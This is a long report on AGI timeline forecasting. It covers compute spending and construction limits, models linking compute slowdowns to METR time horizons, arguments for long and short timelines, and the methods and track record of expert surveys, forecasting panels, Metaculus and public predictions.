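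Stock analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay almost flat until 2030, according to the average forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. On that forecast, only better chips would add to yearly purchases of computing power from 2028 on, and the doubling time would lengthen from nine months to about 1.7 years. But analysts' forecasts have been much too low before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

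If spending instead kept growing 70% a year from $730 billion, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030. Nobody would lend on that scale unless AI revenue had reached trillions of dollars a year by then, which would probably mean AI had already taken over a large part of paid work.

### Construction time

Epoch AI estimates that a developer can build a gigawatt data centre in about 2.1 years. To keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that starts one today will need nearly seven times its present capacity by the time it opens. New chip-packaging plants take three years to reach full output, and their machines take six to eight months to arrive, according to the Hungarian site HardverFokusz's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft has already cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

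The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds anything larger before then, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled about every 11 months instead of every seven.

Long construction times also make the next year or so fairly predictable, since companies have already ordered most of what they will install. Google alone has $924 billion in future purchase commitments. According to Globaia's summary, METR's November assessment of Anthropic found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment, however. A serious slowdown is therefore more likely in 2028 or later than in 2027.

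### An earlier forecast of scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that developers could probably keep increasing training compute about fourfold a year until the end of the decade, reaching training runs of around 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and that electricity and chips would be the tightest limits. A later Epoch report, commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks.

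The study has held up well so far, with training compute growing slightly faster than it assumed. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Reaching the study's end point of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 400 times as much compute. Developers would get there in early 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year, but not until early 2032 if training runs grew only as fast as the supply of new chips. The forecast for 2030 therefore still depends on a few companies getting a growing share of the world's chips.

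### How a compute slowdown would affect time horizons

The best attempt to turn a compute slowdown into a delay is Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their November 2025 model starts from METR's time horizon, Y, and assumes that it depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. They then assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

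growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

As algorithms improve, each further improvement takes more experimental compute (E). Algorithmic efficiency can therefore grow steadily only if E keeps growing, and it then grows at λ/β times the rate of E. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, slower growth in the total slows the growth of both training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

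Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates. One analysis derives from this that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve growth in the horizon. It estimates that doubling training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 1.37 times as long. Doubling experimental compute as well raises this to about 1.85 times once the better algorithms have arrived.

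They tested one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, horizons rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with some flattening at the top. The researchers say that two families are thin evidence. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, because each doubling of compute brings a smaller gain in horizon.

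They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the same horizon arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

The same reasoning applies to METR's latest figures. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at the current rate of 3.6 months per doubling. If compute growth halved immediately, each doubling would take 7.2 months and the whole increase would take 45 months. The last two rows of the table assume instead that the slowdown starts in January 2028.

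| What happens to compute | Months from November 2026 | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 22 | September 2028 |
| Growth halves at once | 45 | August 2030 |
| Growth halves in 2028 | 31 | June 2029 |
| Chip spending stops growing in 2028 | 34 | September 2029 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and a 2,000-hour horizon on software tasks would not be AGI under most definitions. But it shows that the timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. Halving growth in 2028 delays the year-long horizon by 9 months, but it would delay a horizon ten times as long by 21 months. A slowdown that starts in 2028 therefore matters much more to a forecaster whose median is 2035 than to one who expects AGI in 2027, who can almost ignore it. If AGI has not arrived by about 2030, its chance of arriving in any given year after that may well be lower than it is now.

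Results from 2026 don't fit the model well. In the original data, horizons and OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate. Horizons are now growing tenfold a year, which under the model would require roughly tenfold growth in compute. Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending, combined with the usual improvement in chips, would increase its compute only about sixfold. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the expansion of reinforcement learning or AI's own help with research. The model leaves out AI's help by design, and it rules out what researchers call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on the same hardware.

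### Whether better algorithms could make up the difference

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, though anything from 2 to 37 times is consistent with their data. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 17.5-fold. If the growth rate of training compute halved on a logarithmic scale, compute would grow only 2.2-fold a year, and efficiency would have to grow 7.8-fold a year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. On the same scale, algorithmic progress would need to be about 1.6 times as fast as it is now.

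That does not sound impossible. The AI Futures Project took METR's assessment to mean that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic's compute was growing very quickly at the time, and the company needs some of it to test ideas. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to training the models it released.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made this dependence on experiments central to his argument for long timelines. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), he gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, a kind of AGI that doesn't require a body, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years.

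Erdil began by asking when Nvidia's annual revenue would reach $20 trillion, roughly what people worldwide earn each year from jobs they could do remotely. At its long-term exponential growth rate, that would take seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has grown about a tenth as fast since. Erdil expected the growth rate of AI revenue to fall by about 30% with each doubling. If one doubling takes a year, the next three would then take 1.4, 2 and 2.9 years. This moderate slowdown would stretch the estimate from eight years to decades.

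He next considered the hardware needed to run AI workers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at online research. He expected AI to learn last the tasks on which it has the smallest advantage. He therefore thought that automating all remote work would at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. If current trends in chip prices continue, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations a second in 20 years, ten times his estimate for all human brains together.

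Better software could shorten this, but Erdil doubted it would come quickly without more hardware. He thought many important innovations take large experiments to discover and work only in large models, so a million automated researchers with no additional chips would soon be waiting for results. He also thought a researcher's job would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. He called these arguments "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, sometime in the following decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

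His revenue argument looks weaker now, because investment has sped up since he wrote. His estimate had also been falling. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, his median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. The point about experiments does not depend on revenue and is still a serious objection to short timelines.

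The usual reply is that automated researchers could find more efficient methods on the hardware they already have. They could choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones, catch mistakes before an expensive run starts and write software that uses each chip more fully. How much this would help depends on how well research labour can replace compute. An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues gives labour a weight of about two-thirds in producing new algorithms and compute one-third. With those weights, a hundred times as much labour and no extra compute raises the total research input about 22-fold. In their main model, which counts only compute, the extra labour changes nothing. It is hard to tell from past data which model is right, because staff and compute grew together. In practice the gain would be smaller than 22-fold, since automated researchers run on the same chips that their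 experiments need.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, September 2026) treats whether AI self-improvement feeds on itself as a separate question from how much hardware there is. Its model compares how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity with how much harder research becomes as the field advances. The ratio of the first to the second works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each gain produces a larger one in the next development cycle, and below 1 the effect dies away. In the basic model, extra compute speeds up progress without changing the ratio. The length of a cycle also limits the speed. If the ratio is 2 and a new generation of models takes six months, an advantage can at most double every six months.

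In Burtsev's scenarios, hardware delays AGI only if there is too little computing power on the day the software would be ready. If the available computing power is eight times what AGI needs, hardware causes no delay. If it is only three-quarters of what AGI needs, the delay is about 14 months, assuming, as Burtsev does, that computing capacity grows about 28% a year. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be under four months. His numbers are illustrative, and he says that nobody has measured the ones that matter most. Changing only the strength of the feedback moves AGI in his scenarios from more than 21 years away to 4.5.

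### Evidence that would settle it

The clearest evidence would come from a company whose compute growth slowed while it used more and more AI researchers. If its models' time horizons kept doubling about every four months, software progress would be making up for the slower growth in compute. If the growth in time horizons slowed in proportion to compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues would be right. A shortage of memory or money in 2028 could create these conditions.

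Companies could get part of the answer sooner by giving the same automated researchers different amounts of compute and comparing the improvements they find. They could also keep compute fixed and vary the number of researchers. If ten times as many researchers found hardly any more improvements, experiments would be the bottleneck. Burtsev recommends measuring how much of each improvement carries over into the next generation of models, because fast progress alone doesn't show that AI is driving it.

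The companies' spending plans for 2028 will show whether the analysts' forecast of flat spending is right, and the price of high-bandwidth memory will show whether suppliers are catching up with demand.

China offers a rough natural experiment, because American export controls have cut its developers off from most high-bandwidth memory. Yet GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as high on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. A large hardware disadvantage seems to have set it back by months rather than years. But followers can copy methods that the leaders had to discover, so the full effect of having less compute is probably larger than that gap.

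## How predictions of AGI dates have been collected

Until companies run such experiments, predictions of when AGI will arrive must rest largely on opinion. Researchers have been collecting these opinions since the 1970s, and the dates depend heavily on whom they ask and how they word the question. In one large survey, the median answers to two questions about nearly the same event were 69 years apart.

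### Turning public statements into dates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather public predictions of human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala sorted the resulting 95 entries and used them in papers published in 2012 and 2014. To make the predictions comparable, they converted each to a single "median" year, and the middle of those years was 2030.

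AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, later cleaned up the collection and described the changes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, statements not about general AI, survey results counted as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. The median of Armstrong and Sotala's years stayed at 2030, but their mean rose from 2040 to 2046.

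Few people who talk about AI in public mention a probability. AI Impacts therefore looked for two dates in each statement: the latest year for which the speaker implied that human-level AI was unlikely to exist, and the earliest year for which the speaker implied that it was likely. "Likely" here means a chance above 50%. These are the project's own illustrations:

| Statement | Latest "unlikely" year | Earliest "likely" year |
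|---|---|---|
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | 2080 | None |
| "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" | 2050 | None |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD" | None | 3000 |

Some statements give only an "unlikely" year or only a "likely" year, so AI Impacts has two lists with partly different people. The median "unlikely" year is 2033, and the median "likely" year is 2037.

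The two lists are biased in opposite directions. Someone who denies that AI will exist in 2050 may also doubt that it will exist in 2065, so 2050 is probably too early an estimate of her median. Someone who is sure of AI before the year 3000 may expect it in 2060. If both lists included the same sort of people, the true median would lie between their estimates, and a gap of four years is reassuringly small.

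The means are much less useful than the medians. Both means are 2067, three decades later, because a few predictions are for the distant future. Adding one prediction for the year 3000 to 65 predictions that average 2040 would raise the mean by more than 14 years and hardly move the median.

Armstrong and Sotala's rule has a different weakness. It could put a forecast of AI "in about 100 years" half a century later than a forecast of AI "within about 100 years", and AI Impacts doubts that speakers intend that difference. Armstrong and Sotala had also asked whether experts' predictions differed visibly from those of non-experts. AI Impacts did not repeat that test on the corrected data, because judging whether a difference is visible is subjective.

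In the cleaned-up collection, predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI similarly far in the future. The exceptions are six predictions from before 1980, all shorter than the median of 30 years. If those early forecasters had been no different from later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been 1 in 64, so they were probably more optimistic.

Forecasters can publish their own predictions so that others don't have to guess them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, did this in *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He published the list after someone misread his views.

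### Who chooses to make a prediction

People who announce a date have chosen to speak, and AI Impacts suspects that many of them have something exciting to say or an agenda to promote. Surveys also reach people who would never have raised the subject. AI Impacts compared the results of several surveys with public statements by similar people. Compared with those statements, the median date was 11 years later in a set of interviews with AI researchers, 7 years later in a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI, and 23 years later in a survey of technology experts. AGI researchers in the interviews, however, gave dates 2 years earlier than AGI researchers did in public statements. The results of three other surveys fell within the range of the public statements.

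AI Impacts concludes that the dates predicted in surveys are about a decade later than those in statements, though only about half of its comparisons show this. The groups it compared were small and hard to match. But the "likely" years taken from statements are often later than the speaker's real median, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

Selection also happens earlier, when people decide what to work on. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, so a survey could lean towards early dates even if every researcher answered it. Among predictions made since 2000 in the MIRI collection, the median was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' earlier dates may reflect enthusiasm, greater knowledge of the subject, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

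The same difficulty affects recent figures from AI companies. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults for *The AI expectations gap*, and found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People who expect rapid progress have more reason to join such a company. But the staff also get more out of AI, with 59% saying that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans who use AI at work. That experience may explain some of the gap in expectations.

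In 2021, Eli Lifland tried to correct for selection bias in his forecasts by generally discounting the views of people in AI and AI safety, because he thought the field attracted those with short timelines, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median for transformative AI was then about 2060. By January 2026, his median for AGI was 2035. Even if the correction removed a bias, it also led him to give too little weight to people he later came to agree with.

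Some also suspect that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to live to see it, a pattern sometimes called the Maes-Garreau law. If so, older people should give nearer dates. AI Impacts found a correlation of -0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, which is practically zero.

### Surveys of researchers

In the 1970s the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 researchers in AI and computer science. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) describes them as "not especially optimistic". Several of the later surveys on its list were informal, including a blogger's poll of his readers. These are the medians for some of the better-known ones:

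| Survey | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | 26 technology experts | 2085 |
| AI@50 conference | Conference-goers | 2056 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 attendees | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | Attendees concerned about AGI's effects | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Several groups of experts | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 2061 |
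| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |

The listed dates do not form a trend, because the organisers asked different people about different machines. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those estimates were for a machine that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person, a much easier milestone than the one in AI Impacts' surveys.

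AI Impacts' own surveys are easier to compare with one another. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts contacts researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and asks them almost the same questions each time. It also reports that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023. A change in the answers is therefore fairly good evidence that researchers have changed their minds. The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. (The first report on the 2022 survey gave 2059, and the later comparison implies 2060.) OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between those two surveys is the obvious explanation.

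A survey's average forecast combines the views of people who disagree. Asian respondents to the 2016 survey expected AGI in 30 years and North Americans in 74, according to Dilmegani in *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* (2025). More replies from Asia could have produced an earlier date without anyone changing their mind.

A survey's result also depends on how the answers are averaged. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that researchers must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves. Suppose three people answer late in 2023. They put the 50% point 10, 20 and 200 years away, and each believes that the chance of arrival is the same in every remaining year. The middle answer is 2043. The average of the three curves passes 50% after about 25 and a half years, in 2049, because the most doubtful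 person's curve is still below 10% and lowers the average. Neither method is wrong, but a newspaper that compared one survey's middle answer with another's averaged curve could report a change in opinion when there had been none.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At the time of the survey, the best AI models had 50% time horizons of about an hour at most, compared with up to 27 hours in November 2026. Large surveys like this are good for comparing opinion across years but too slow to show what researchers think now.

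### Tasks and occupations

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about full automation of labour. The two questions were very close in meaning but got very different answers.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

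An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what would stop them from doing every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the respondents' dates put it 69 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual gave inconsistent answers.

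Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by arguing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question doesn't require deployment, since an occupation can be automatable long before anyone automates it, but some respondents may have considered it anyway. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind a whole job, with its clients, colleagues and responsibilities, while "task" suggests the sort of exercise used to test AI.

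The 10% dates differ by only ten years, so the wording affects the later part of the forecast much more than the near term. Responses to both questions are similar on whether AI researchers see a real chance of AGI by the late 2030s, but the median date falls in this century or the next depending on the wording.

Press reports usually quote the HLMI date. AI Impacts acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that this headline date was biased because it left out the answers about labour. Including them would make the date later, but how much later depends on how one combines the answers to two questions that should have had the same answer. Because the answers differed, most of the researchers probably have no settled date in mind and work one out when they read the question.

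### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists new questions every month. The panel also includes superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Because many panelists answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, for example, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

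From 20 April to 11 May 2026 LEAP asked about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
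- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is demanding because a single occupation that the machine cannot do is enough to keep it from counting as AGI. It is lenient in other respects. The machine does not have to do physical work, it may cost more than a person, and it is compared with workers in 2025, so workers who later improve with the help of AI do not make the standard harder to meet. A machine that did all desk work at ten times the human wage would qualify once its cost had halved.

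A footnote in the same publication gives a different definition, a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". It drops the price limit and replaces the 90th percentile with the best human, so anyone who quotes it alongside LEAP's dates may be describing a different system.

The panel forecast a vote: whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Supposing that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. To get an overall forecast, we have to multiply by the 80%:

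| By | Experts' chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI passes 50% around 2057 or 2058. This estimate is approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" gives an earlier date because it leaves out a condition.

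The panel also forecast METR's measurements. The median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Experts and superforecasters expected AI to reach the same success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and METR reported a model at just over three hours before the survey closed. METR's report on Anthropic then led many forecasters to move their dates earlier, as *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described on 18 November. LEAP collected its AGI dates before that shift, so they may be later than the panelists now believe.

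### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes in detail a question from LEAP's first survey. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes.

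The critic objected that no scenario described AI making almost no progress. Someone who expected that had to choose "slow", and might also take the scenarios as a hint about what was reasonable to expect. One of the LEAP researchers replied that "best matching" covered progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. AI has since come much closer to that scenario's description of software work, but the question was still flawed, because leaving out a possible answer can influence people even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

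The stronger complaint was that the institute had reported a predicted vote share as a probability. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if every forecaster were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, they would all answer 23% while believing that "rapid" had no chance of winning the vote. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

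The LEAP researcher defended asking experts to predict votes as a way to reward accuracy on questions with no objective answer. By December 2025, however, the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The question about AGI in 2026 does not have this fault, because it asked for the probability that a majority would agree.

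The critic also cited a 2023 survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The LEAP researcher called this a problem of measuring very small probabilities, not of wording in general. That distinction is fair, and forecasts that put AGI at 20% or 50% should be affected much less by this problem. The gap between tasks and occupations is a better reason to doubt those forecasts, though the researcher thought people could reasonably dispute that the two are equivalent.

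### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, so its forecasts can change within days of news, which no large survey can do. Each question has a resolution criterion, and the two best-known questions about AGI both require a single system to pass several tests.

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. The system must pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, in which it converses by text and judges try to tell it from a person. It must score at least 90% on a test of sentences that take common sense to interpret, and match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

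The harder question is about a "general" AI system, which must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and sound as well as text. It must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects with at least 75% accuracy in each and 90% on average, solve 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

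In May 2025 Dilmegani listed the forecasts as 2026 for the easier question and 2030 for the harder one. By early 2026, Sarma and colleagues placed the central estimates of both prediction markets and compute-based models in the 2030s. All of these dates are well before the 2050 and 2047 that LEAP's panelists gave, but the panelists were forecasting a different kind of AI. An AI could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be a worse accountant or lawyer than most professionals, while one that fully met LEAP's definition might be unable to assemble a model car.

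People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who answer questions about AGI probably expect it sooner than most people do. Precise criteria define what would count as AGI for a question, but they don't remove this selection bias.

### Pooled counts

Some publications try to get around small samples by pooling predictions from different sources. AIMultiple, a technology research company, analysed what it called 8,590 predictions of AGI or the singularity, a total that combines 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 answers on Metaculus and 12 well-known individuals. There are several problems with how these were added together, so the large total does not make the result precise.

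The predictions are about different events. One survey asked about machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, and another asked about 99% of paid tasks. One of the Metaculus questions was about passing a Turing test, and Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than the smartest person. An average of these dates would not be a forecast of when any one of these events will happen.

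The count also includes some people more than once. The 3,290 Metaculus answers come from four questions, so anyone who answered all four is counted four times. Of the survey respondents, 3,868 (73%) answered the same questionnaire, which AI Impacts sent out in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Other entries are mistaken or do not belong. The list includes the 475 respondents to the AAAI survey, although AAAI never asked them for a date. Dilmegani gives the 2023 survey's date for HLMI as 2040 instead of 2047, and leaves out its date of 2116 for full automation of labour. He reports about 2050 for the AGI-09 conference, but AI Impacts gives a median of 2040. He also writes that most experts consider AGI inevitable, but in a 2019 survey on his list, 21% of the 32 respondents said it would never happen.

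A pooled count can still be useful as a list of surveys to look up, but readers would learn more from three of those surveys and their questions than from the total.

### How the press misreported Kokotajlo's dates

Journalists misreported Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by comparing numbers that were not comparable. Early in 2026, news reports gave the impression that he had moved his AGI forecast from 2027 to 2034. His group published a correction that January, naming The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror among others.

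The old date of 2027 was the group's mode, the year it thought most likely, whereas Kokotajlo's median when *AI 2027* came out was 2028, according to the AI Futures Project. The new date came from a forecasting model on the group's website. By default, the model used the assumptions of Lifland, who expected AGI several years later than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030.

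Of the apparent seven-year delay, about two and a half years were a real change of mind, one came from comparing a mode with a median, and about three and a half came from attributing Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo. These figures treat a forecast that gives only a year as meaning the middle of that year. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or new modes very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

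To set the record straight, Lifland compiled a history of Kokotajlo's medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

Even this list required some of the interpretation that AI Impacts applied to the MIRI collection. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave no median, only a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Lifland guessed that this "maybe means something like 2070", though a constant yearly chance would put the median at about 2061. The entry for November 2020 comes from a remark about the "point of no return", which need not coincide with the arrival of AGI.

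Readers could easily make the opposite mistake with the group's November 2026 update. Its title says that the "intelligence explosion" looks likely to happen in 2027 after all, but this refers to automated AI research. The lowest chance Lifland and colleagues give of AGI, as the group defines it, arriving before 2028 is only 35%.

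## How the predictions have fared

Everyone who predicted human-level AI by a year that has already passed was wrong, at least under most definitions. But many people who predicted in 2024 or 2025 what AI would be able to do by 2026 underestimated it.

Early AGI predictions have a poor record partly because of when predictions can be scored. Until AGI exists, anyone checking can score only the dates that have passed, and all of those were too early. A forecast of 2060 may prove too late, but no one can know that until AGI arrives.

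### Early dates for human-level AI

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online list, quotes the best-known early failures. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", which meant by 1985. His prediction roughly matches what survey researchers now call full automation of labour, except that it leaves out price.

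The archive also quotes Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as saying in 1970 that there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The quote comes from *Life* magazine, which Minsky later said had misquoted him. A safer example of his optimism is his 1967 prediction that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", which the archive takes to mean by 1997.

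Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, was confident in 1988 that exponential growth in computing would lead to "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010", in the archive's wording. According to the archive, computing hardware improved as he had forecast, but it did not produce the abilities he expected by then.

Some early predictions came true late. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997.

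### Missed dates from company heads

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Jessica Taylor, who scores AI predictions every year under the name jessicata, judged this mostly false, though she found it hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure", which is by the end of 2026.

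Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. Taylor marked this false, and her readers disagreed about what he had meant. Counting every line of code written anywhere would make the claim easy to satisfy, since a simple script can produce millions of useless lines. She preferred to count code that large technology companies adopted, and thought AI's share of it was below 90% in September 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei seems to have been right about the direction but too early.

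AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as another miss. But Altman wrote only that "we may see" the first such agents that year, which is hard to score as right or wrong.

Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she evaluated overestimated AI. She added that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress, so her sample leans towards optimists.

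### Forecasts that were too slow

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by starting from forecasts that people had been asked to make. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared 18 months of progress with his own expectations and those of several groups. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

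Many of his figures come from LEAP, the expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
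| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
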